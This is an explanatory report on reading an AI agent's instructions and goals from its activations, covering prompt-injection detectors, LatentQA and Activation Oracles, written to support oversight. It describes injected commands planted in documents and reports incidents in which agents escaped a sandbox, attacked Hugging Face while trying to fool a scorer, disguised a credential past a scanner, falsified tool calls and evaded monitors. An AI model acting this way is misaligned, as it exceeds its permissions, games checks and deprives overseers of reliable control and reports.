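# Recovering a language model's active instructions from its hidden activations

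## What an agent's instructions are and why its outputs may not show them

A large language model is a program that extends a passage of text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it. Developers turn such a model into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as functions that read an inbox or make a bank transfer, and running it in a loop. *Sapien* (2026) describes this loop as a control program giving the model its current context, which consists of the task and the record of earlier tool calls with their results. The model then either outputs the next tool call or ends the task.

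An agent receives instructions from several sources at once. Its operator sets rules, the user makes a request, and some of the documents it opens contain text written as commands. The model also infers goals that nobody wrote down. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally, have begun trying to read all of these from the model's activations and state them in plain language, so that a person overseeing the agent can see which instructions and goals it is following.

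### The instruction set

*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) sorts such a collection into instructions, constraints, prohibitions and subgoals. A model's *instruction set* is all the items that apply to it at a given moment.

An example adapted from theirs shows how quickly the set of instructions grows. A user tells an office assistant to email a colleague, be polite, give the date of a meeting, and not reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. To find the date, the assistant opens the notes of a planning call. Someone has planted an instruction in the notes for any AI that reads them to recommend a particular calendar product.

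| Item | Kind | Where it is written | Trace in the finished email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the colleague | Instruction | User's request | The email itself |
| Be polite | Constraint | User's request | The tone, though many models are polite unprompted |
| Give the meeting date | Constraint | User's request | The date |
| Do not reveal the party | Prohibition | User's request | None |
| Offer an innocent reason for the meeting | Subgoal | Nowhere | A reason that looks like any other |
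| Recommend the calendar product | Instruction from an outsider | Retrieved notes | A sentence that could pass for a friendly tip |

The kinds overlap ("be polite" could also be classed as an instruction), but the distinctions between them matter little compared with who each item came from. The user wrote four of the six items and an outsider wrote one. The assistant inferred the remaining item, the pretext for the meeting, without being asked for one, and the user may not have wanted a lie.

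The planted line is a *prompt injection*, an instruction that someone places in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. *PRISM* includes a similar test case, in which a "processing note" inside a meeting transcript directs the assistant to present HubSpot, a brand of sales software, as objectively superior. Injections can work because tool results reach the model as text alongside the user's request, and nothing forces the model to give them less authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "principal trust inversion" for the way tool outputs re-enter the agent's planning as if authoritative, although they are its least trustworthy input.

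A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model is given, or trained, to pursue while concealing it. The objective usually comes from how the agent was set up, not from something it reads. Gressel and colleagues describe an assistant whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) directs it to push one academic programme on the people it advises by framing every alternative as failure.

### Why the email and the prompt can both mislead

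Suppose the assistant sends a polite email with the right date and no mention of the party. An overseer who reads only the email cannot tell that the assistant was forbidden to mention the party, because an assistant that had never heard of it could have written the same words. A covert goal is even harder to detect because the model is also instructed to conceal it, and the better it follows that instruction, the less evidence its output contains. In general, many different sets of instructions can produce the same output, so the output alone may not show which set the model was given.

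Reading everything the agent read would reveal the prohibition and the planted line, which may be enough for many purposes. It would not reveal the pretext, which appears in no document. It would also miss an objective that a model adopts on its own in response to learning it is under inspection, a possibility Gressel and colleagues raise.

Reading the prompt can also lead to false alarms. The planted instruction is in the notes whether or not the assistant follows it, so an overseer who treated every written instruction as active would flag agents that had correctly ignored it.

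Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involved real agents and real damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that found an improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then posted its results on GitHub as the contest asked. Nobody had planted the contest's instructions as an attack. An overseer who read both sets of instructions would have seen that they conflicted, but not which the model would follow.

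In the same report, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent may no longer follow a rule it was given at the start of a task many hours earlier, so anyone who infers its current aims from its prompt may be wrong.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a much larger incident. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of software break-in exercises, and instructed them to use only one specified vulnerability in each. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR had AI systems tag the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour. The AI systems tagged 97 of the 100 as interested in the scorer, the program that was to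 grade them, and about 60 percent as mainly motivated by that interest. METR had no time to check the tags closely, so the figures are rough.

No prompt contained the goal of fooling the scorer. Many of the exercises were impossible as set, and the agents had gathered from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents also received requests from one another on an improvised message board, and METR thinks they may have taken these requests for instructions. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope and then carried on with it, so they had not lost track of the original restriction. Neither incident is isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which the agents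 of leading AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or falsified their results.

### What the model computes between prompt and output

Software first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. At each token's position a layer reads the current vector, draws in information from earlier positions through a mechanism by the name of attention, and computes an update. It then adds the update to what was there:

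vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's update

The *residual stream* is the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the stream's final state at the last position. *Activations* are the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each token, and research on recovering instructions works mostly with those of the residual stream. The model computes new activations for every text, whereas its weights stay the same after training.

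Even a small model produces a large number of activation values. Gressel and colleagues mainly use Qwen3.5-9B as their *target model*, the model they observe without changing its weights. Each of its residual-stream vectors holds 4,096 numbers, so 128 tokens produce more than half a million numbers at a single layer.

The prompt influences the next token only through the model's activations. If the user's prohibition is what keeps the word "party" out of the email, then some activations must differ from what they would have been without the prohibition, even though the email may show no sign of the difference. This is a reason to look for instructions in the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the difference or put it into words.

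### What an overseer can read

The most direct evidence about an agent is its record of tool calls, file changes and messages. These actions also cause the harm, so they are a natural place to start, but they show what the agent did better than what it was trying to do. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones.

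Records of actions can be false. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though every case it found was a small test.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a *chain of thought*, and this has been a very good source of evidence. The model that disguised the credential wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. METR based its account of why agents attacked Hugging Face on the same kind of text. The volume of text is a difficulty. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to give most of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

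A more serious difficulty is that the reasoning may become less revealing. In 2025, OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that described monitoring reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A passage of Astra's system card in *Astra is hard to monitor* ties monitorability to how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains.

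Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include such information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

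A model's design may also affect how much its outputs show. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes the vectors through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it outputs a word. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might adopt and extend the technique, which could make models' reasoning steps completely opaque to people.

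An overseer who asks the agent what its instructions are gets an answer from the same model under the same instructions, so the answer may not reveal them. An assistant told to keep quiet about the party may well leave the party out of its answer, and one with a covert sales goal has instructions to hide that goal.

Activations are appealing as evidence because an overseer can record them without asking the model for anything. However, Gressel and colleagues cite work in which attackers disguised activations to get past detectors, and a person cannot interpret half a million numbers without a tool. The older tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property chosen beforehand. A probe might flag that the assistant's notes contained an injection, but the overseer could not learn from it that the injection concerned a calendar product, or that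 there was also a party to keep secret.

An *interpreter* is a model trained to take the target model's activations as input and write text about them. PRISM, for example, outputs a bulleted list of instructions. Because an interpreter writes free-form text, it can name an instruction that no one thought to look for. It can also write a fluent but false statement about the activations or the text that produced them, an error called *confabulation*.

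An instruction is *represented* if it can be recovered from the model's activations, and *operative* if it changes what the model does. A model can represent a planted instruction without following it, so finding an instruction in the activations does not show that it is operative.

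## Detecting a change of task with TaskTracker

The simplest way to use activations here is to detect that a new instruction has entered the model's context, without identifying it. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built such a detector, called TaskTracker. It looks for *task drift*, their term for any departure from the user's request caused by external data. A planted request for a poem counts as much as a planted request for passwords, because they think a model should never execute any instruction it finds in data. They therefore don't have to decide which instructions are malicious.

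### Two readings and a subtraction

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example has received its user's request and is about to read the notes from the planning call. TaskTracker works in four steps.

1. It gives the model the user's request alone, inside a template that asks the model to complete the sentence "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". It records the activations at the last token and stops before the model writes an answer.
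2. It gives the model the request followed by the notes, in the same template, and records the last-token activations again.
3. It subtracts the first reading from the second, layer by layer.
4. A small classifier takes the difference and outputs a score for how likely the notes are to contain an instruction.

Abdelnabi and colleagues call the difference an *activation delta*:

delta = activations after request and data − activations after request alone

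The last token is a convenient place to read activations because attention can bring information there from every earlier position, and the template should make information about instructions more prominent there. A user can ask for anything, so finding an instruction in the second reading would be weak evidence by itself that the task had changed. Subtracting the first reading as a baseline removes much of what the user's own request contributed.

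They tried two classifiers. One is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the delta at one layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the data is *poisoned*, meaning that it contains an injected task. The other replaces the subtraction with a learned distance. A small network converts each reading, usually from several layers at once, into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Training moves the vector for a request alone closer to the vector for a request with clean data, and further from vectors for poisoned data, by minimising

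loss = D(request, clean)² − D(request, poisoned)² + 0.3

where D is the distance between two of the network's vectors. The loss falls to zero once the poisoned reading's squared distance exceeds the clean one's by 0.3. In use, a large distance between the two readings counts as drift.

### The results of 2024

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained separate classifiers for six models, from a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion weights to a Llama-3 model with 70 billion. The training set held about 418,000 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Each example paired a user's task with a paragraph from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the poisoned ones had an extra instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. These extra instructions were ordinary requests, such as trivia questions and translation tasks. The researchers then tested the classifiers on malicious instructions,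 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training) and coding tasks, none of which were in the training set.

They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a test set of about 31,000 examples of each kind, the linear probe reached at least 0.99 at the best layer of every model. The learned distance reached at least 0.98 with the best choice of layers.

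The two classes in the test set differed in more than the injection, because the clean documents came from HotPotQA, a dataset of longer passages, and most of the poisoned ones came from SQuAD. A smaller experiment on the 3.8-billion-weight model matched the classes better, using SQuAD paragraphs and the same questions in both. In the clean examples the question was an ordinary part of the prose, while in the poisoned ones it was addressed to the model. The probe could hardly tell the classes apart in the early layers (0.58 to 0.62) but scored about 0.99 from the middle layers on. This is fairly good evidence that the deeper layers distinguish a question put to the model from one that merely appears in the text.

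TaskTracker's score fell to 0.934 on a harder, private set of about 13,000 cases, which included long documents, several languages and subtler wording. A commercial classifier that had been trained on similar data scored 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on such data raised its score to 0.989.

The score is a poor indicator of whether an attack worked, because distances were similar whether the model carried out the injected task, refused it or silently ignored it.

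An obvious alternative is to let the model finish the template's sentence and then read its list of requests. The researchers tried this and often got generic answers, such as a promise to provide accurate information, and occasionally tasks that nobody had given. The lists had some value, since the models still named the new task when an injection told them to keep it secret. But the researchers found the lists hard to use as a test for drift, and generating them took more computation than classifying activations.

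### What a probe may learn instead

These results are limited to 2024 models and to single exchanges in which one block of data follows one request. Later work has also made near-perfect scores less reassuring, because a classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers intended.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, training probes on the last-token activations of seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training and contain only harmful requests, accuracy fell to between 0 and 43 percent, meaning that the probes classified most of these requests as harmless.

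A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences did almost as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, which suggested that the probes might be using surface cues too. To check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the characteristic phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

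Three of the models classified the requests with above 96 percent accuracy when Wang and colleagues asked them to, so the probes had relied on an easier cue than the one the models could use.

Wang and colleagues did not test TaskTracker, and the comparison favours it in some respects. Its training data used the same kinds of request and paragraph in both classes, which removes many cues of this sort. Instruction-like phrasing is also much closer to what an injection detector should find than what a harm detector should. Still, Abdelnabi and colleagues could not say what the deltas capture. They thought the success of some early layers might suggest that the deltas capture structure and position more than meaning.

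In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied a problem closer to TaskTracker's, using probes to detect injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests together. The probes used plain activations, without TaskTracker's subtraction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with 96.6 percent accuracy.

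Injection detectors that read only text can also generalise poorly. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated fifteen of them. One, PIGuard, caught 95 percent of the injections in one benchmark and 2 percent in another, with its threshold set each time to flag 1 percent of the harmless inputs. Liu attributes the difference mainly to the form of the training inputs, and PIGuard had trained on material from the benchmark where it did well.

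### Probing an agent at every step

An agent reads many documents in one run, so a monitor has to check for injections repeatedly. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to do this on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. Their main data source was AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel assistants and plants injections in the results their tools return. The probe uses the activations just before each of the agent's turns, without subtracting an earlier reading. It predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection, even if the agent doesn't go on to obey it.

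The probes reached AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, operator instructions and applications that were all absent from training. These figures slightly overstate the probes' performance because each model's best layer was chosen on the same test data.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that a classifier can do well on this kind of test without access to the model. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool result longer. A classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Holding out attacks or applications doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works in the test data too.

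They then trained probes on six open models using Dong and colleagues' method and compared each attack with a *clean twin*, the same moment in the same task without the injection. In familiar applications, the median AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. The probes had therefore learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also flagged most of the clean twins. To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks and attackers' requests without any formatting. The table shows the share of cases that each probe flagged at the default threshold, as medians over the six models.

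| What the agent has just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

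Only the cases in the last row should trigger an alarm. The retrained probe is much better in familiar applications. In new applications, it raises few false alarms but misses about four in ten plain-text attacks at this threshold. A team deploying it would therefore need to check the threshold for each product.

Kale and Vishwanath point out that TaskTracker's comparison holds the conversation fixed, which is a reason to subtract a baseline. Subtraction alone would not remove the formatting cue, because a harmless notice that looks like a command also appears only in the second reading.

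Step-level probes can also track other properties. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether each step of a Llama-2-7B agent was leading to success or failure in two simulated text environments. They labeled each step by running many continuations from it and checking how those ended, and they report high accuracy in both environments. In one example, an agent sent to find a roll of toilet paper starts sensibly and then invents a drawer that doesn't exist. An injection detector would miss this error because it didn't come from an injected instruction.

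### What a score gives an overseer

A classifier is more practical to run than an interpreter that writes text. TaskTracker needs two passes over the input and generates no words. Without the template, the linear probe can reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and on Mistral 7B it still scored at least 0.995 from layer 7 onward. Keeping the template may also add little compute. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes adding a short instruction to a temporary copy of the model's stored computation, reading the activations once and discarding the copy.

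An operator can also choose the detector's sensitivity. Kale and Vishwanath set one of their thresholds so that the probe flagged 1 percent of normal tool results in the applications used for training. This required no examples of attacks. At that threshold, the retrained probe caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications, and 82 percent in new ones. The operator can count the false alarms on harmless traffic and decide whether the rate is tolerable.

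An interpreter's output is harder to grade than a probe's. Interpreters can confabulate, so a person or another language model has to compare each statement with a list of the instructions that really applied. Generating the text also takes longer. It is therefore sensible for an overseer with both tools to run the probe first and use the interpreter only on the cases the probe flags.

The overseer could read high-scoring planning notes to look for the planted instruction, which the score itself would not reveal, and the detector can narrow the search. When Abdelnabi and colleagues fed a document to the model word by word, the distance began to rise at the injected instruction and kept rising as the model read more of it. Logs can also help locate an injection. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a classifier that labels every step of a recorded run as benign, an injection point, hijacked or a failed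 injection, without using activations.

After locating an instruction, an overseer still has to work out how it relates to the rest of the task. If the user had asked the assistant to carry out the action items in the notes, some instructions there would be part of the job. In the NanoGPT incident, the useful fact was that the contest's rule on where to post contradicted OpenAI's. An overseer needs the content of both instructions to see that kind of conflict, and a single score doesn't provide it.

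TaskTracker's baseline also limits which instructions it can detect. A covert sales goal in the operator's system prompt is already present when the detector takes its first reading, before the data arrives, so subtracting that reading tends to remove the goal. The pretext that the assistant invents for the meeting is hard to detect for a different reason. It can arise without any instruction in the notes, and TaskTracker's training examples contained no such goals.

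## Questioning activations with LatentQA and Activation Oracles

One way to recover an instruction's content is to give the activations to a language model and ask it a question about them. A probe's score doesn't provide this content.

The first versions of this idea needed no special training. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced SelfIE. Both methods copy an activation from one run of a model into another run of the same model, which then continues the text. For example, to find out what a model has computed about Italy, a researcher can start a second run with the words "The official currency of" followed by a placeholder, replace the placeholder's vector with the one recorded for Italy, and read what the model writes next.

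In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) describe these methods as often brittle. The early layers of a model normally receive vectors that represent words, and a vector from the middle of the network is quite different, so the model may interpret it poorly. They therefore trained the second copy to read such vectors. On six kinds of factual question about people, places and products, Patchscopes averaged 32 percent accuracy with Llama-3-8B, and linear probes trained for each kind of question averaged 38 percent. The trained copy averaged 70 percent, although its training data included none of these kinds of question.

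### How LatentQA makes its training data

Pan and colleagues define *LatentQA* as the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. The main obstacle is that nobody knows in general what a given activation represents, so there is no list of correct answers. Pan and colleagues got around this by producing activations whose cause they knew. They put an instruction before an ordinary user message, recorded the target model's activations, and asked questions whose answers followed from the instruction. For the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", one question might be how the assistant will speak, and the answer is "Like a pirate".

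OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the dataset. It proposed thousands of instructions, expanded each into a short dialogue with a reply that followed the instruction, and wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Some questions are about the assistant's behaviour, and others are about what the instruction would imply in a new situation. The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 goals (such as using alliteration in the next sentence), 3,359 personas, and 8,703 items in which the prompt supplies some information.

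An interpreter could learn to do this task just by copying out the instruction, because the activations at the instruction's own tokens still contain traces of the individual words. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations from later tokens, which still receive information about the instruction through attention. The table paraphrases one of their examples, in which the instruction is to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris and the user then asks for thoughts about setting ambitious goals.

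| Activations the interpreter receives | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | How does the assistant craft its responses? | With a brief note of self-assured victory |
| The user's message only | How will the model talk about past difficulties? | With superiority, as if overcoming them came naturally |
| The user's message and the reply | What will the model add to a talk about realistic expectations? | That others may need them, but it does not |

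The interpreter, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target model. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the target model on the prompt and record its residual stream at layer 15, near the middle of the network.
2. Give the interpreter a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question, and replace the placeholders' vectors at its first layer with the recorded ones.
3. Adjust the interpreter to make the reference answer more probable, that is, to increase log p(answer | activations, question).

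The adjustment changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Pan and colleagues chose the source and destination layers by comparing 25 combinations. They think the middle layers work best as a source because they hold the richest information about meaning, and that the first layer works best as a destination because the interpreter can then use all its layers to process what it receives.

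### Recovering a hidden system prompt

In LatentQA's main reading test, a system prompt told Llama-3-8B to pretend to be a particular person, and the model then answered five everyday requests. The interpreter received only the activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 read the interpreter's answers and chose the persona from a list of 25 names, none of which had appeared in the interpreter's training data. One list mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, and a harder one contained only scientists.

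The procedure identified the persona in 100 percent of cases on the mixed list and 92 percent on the list of scientists. SelfIE scored about 76 points lower on both. GPT-4, working from the text of the dialogues, including the assistant's replies, scored 2.7 points lower than the procedure on the mixed list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists. In one case the replies hinted at codebreaking, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only the interpreter's answers pointed to Shannon. With a model of 1 billion weights as both target and interpreter, accuracy fell to 30 percent on the mixed list and 12 percent on the scientists.

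These figures are good evidence that activations at the user's words carry information about an earlier system prompt. But they overstate how well an overseer could recover an unknown prompt, because choosing from 25 names is much easier than stating an instruction from scratch. The researchers also relied on knowing the right answer. When GPT-4 chose wrongly, they added material from another dialogue and let it try again. For the harder list, they asked the interpreter about the assistant's most famous discovery, a question that makes sense only if one already knows the persona is a scientist. The comparison with GPT-4 is also limited, because GPT-4 never saw the system prompt, whereas an overseer who has the prompt can read it.

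### Editing the target model through the interpreter

A user can also change the target model with the trained interpreter. They choose a question and the answer they want to be true, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then compute the *gradient*, which shows how to nudge each number in the activations to make the interpreter more likely to give that answer. Pan and colleagues use this gradient to update an adapter on the target model's own layers, so the change persists after they remove the interpreter.

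When steered to love the Golden Gate Bridge, Llama-3-8B recommended spending ten dollars at the bridge's toll plaza. Steering the model to be less biased had a small effect on a dataset of paired sentences that differ in one stereotype. The share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability fell from 64.3 to 60.9 percent, but none of the four other methods tested significantly improved both measures of bias. When steered towards being a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, the model gave harmful answers to all 30 dangerous requests, compared with none without steering.

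Pan and colleagues cite the steering results as evidence that the interpreter's answers aren't fabricated, since an interpreter that hadn't learned a concept could hardly steer a model towards it. This argument is reasonable for the concepts they tested, but it doesn't verify any particular answer about a new activation, which is what an overseer would rely on. Steering also differs from monitoring because it changes the model being observed, and the rogue personas show that it can remove a model's safety training.

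### Activation Oracles

LatentQA's interpreter learned from one kind of data, and its tests were fairly close to that data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether more varied training would produce an interpreter that could answer questions of almost any kind. They released the work in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their training mixture has about a million examples:

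- 64,000 questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA dataset.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive, a statement is true or a sentence is in the past tense.
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from chat logs.

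The prediction exercises need no human or AI labels, because the surrounding text supplies the answer, so researchers can make as many as they like. They seem to help, since a mixture that included them did better on most measures than one without them when both had 400,000 examples.

The injection method also changed. The oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations come from, then has one question mark per activation as a placeholder, and then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation to the vector already at its placeholder:

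new vector = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at that position, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations of very different sizes enter the oracle at a similar scale. When Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h outright, as LatentQA does, the vectors at the placeholders grew during training to as much as 100,000 times their normal length.

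### Secrets and goals from fine-tuning

The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Each oracle had been trained on activations from an ordinary model and now had to read those of altered copies it had not seen before. The researchers prompted each altered model to reveal its secret, got a harmless reply, and asked the oracle one question about the activations.

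| What the target model conceals | Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A word it gives clues to but never states (20 models) | What is the secret word in this text? | 21% |
| The user's gender, which it has learned and denies knowing | What gender is most likely being referred to? | 97% |
| An instruction in its prompt, written in an encoding called base64 | What does the extra hidden instruction say exactly, word for word? | 59% |

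The oracles beat the best earlier method based on the model's internals in all three tests. That method scored 4 percent on the secret words and 52 percent on the encoded instructions. A much simpler method, which needs no access to the internals, is to start a sentence such as "The secret is..." in the user's part of the conversation and let the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat this method in two tests and did worse in the third.

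The encoded instruction is the closest of the three to this report's subject, because the model both follows and conceals it. The result is encouraging, but the setup made the oracle's task easier. The question presupposes that an extra hidden instruction exists. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each test and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. GPT-4.1 then extracted the instruction from the oracle's conversational answer.

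In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave each model an innocent request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They then asked the oracle an open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers, questioned the models, and guessed what the training had been about. Its guesses averaged 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method that required tuning for each task scored the same. Most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow topic, so 2 may have been close to the highest achievable score.

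The oracles did less well at reading facts from a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the preferences of 100 fictional people and then supplied only a name. When asked for the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35 percent. The open models were right more than 80 percent of the time when asked such questions directly. The oracles often guess wrongly, and they usually answer even when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

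### A better recipe

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported that the oracles were hard to use, partly because they confabulated and gave many answers too vague to be wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced some of these problems to the training data. LatentQA's questions are often about details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, which may teach an interpreter to guess or answer vaguely.

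Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new questions about the target model's reasoning. It cut a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. This rewards an interpreter for reading what the model will write next, not just what it has already written.

The tests used AObench, a new set of eleven tasks for oracles, such as predicting whether a model is about to abandon its line of reasoning. Scores are adjusted so that guessing scores zero. Under matched training on Qwen3-8B, the original recipe scored 0.244. Two changes, tested separately, improved on this: using the new questions raised the score to 0.310, and training the oracle to predict the target model's own reasoning instead of web text raised it to 0.274. Reading activations from a slightly deeper layer added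 about 0.025, and reading from five neighbouring layers together added about 0.05. With all of these changes and a doubled injection strength, the score was 0.435.

Bauer and colleagues judge the improved oracle to be marginally more capable and substantially more usable. Its descriptions became more specific. The new questions at first increased confabulation, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making claims definite enough to be false. Later changes more than offset this increase, but the improved oracle still confabulates frequently.

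Two of their findings matter for anyone who uses such a tool. The first is that the original oracle gave better answers when it received activations from more tokens. When they asked it why a model was about to change course, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text with about 20 tokens, and did better with 50.

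The second is that repeated sampling can expose guesses. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time when it read a single token. The researchers then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3 percent of those. An overseer could use the same filter to decide which answers to trust, but would get no answer most of the time.

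### Oracles that cannot report one concept

Bauer and colleagues suggest training future oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models to make them better at spotting what fine-tuning has changed. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tried a similar approach in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, but it backfired.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave clues to the word and others refused to discuss it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers every time, and compared these oracles with a base oracle trained on the unaltered model. One might expect the oracle trained on the leaf model to be the best at finding "leaf". Instead it was usually the worst. For the clue-giving models trained only on the word game, the results were:

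| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact hidden word |
|---|---|
| The unaltered model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller, but training on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage.

A linear probe on the failing oracle's own late layers could still identify the concealed word well above chance, so the oracle represented the word but didn't output it. The probability of the correct word recovered the most when Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the fine-tuned adapter only in layers 18 to 23. Switching it off in the early layers didn't help.

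A plausible explanation, which they did not test directly, is that training taught the oracle to ignore the trace of "leaf" in every activation from the leaf model. The training questions are about other matters, such as reviews and verb tenses, so an oracle that let the trace influence its answers would do worse on them.

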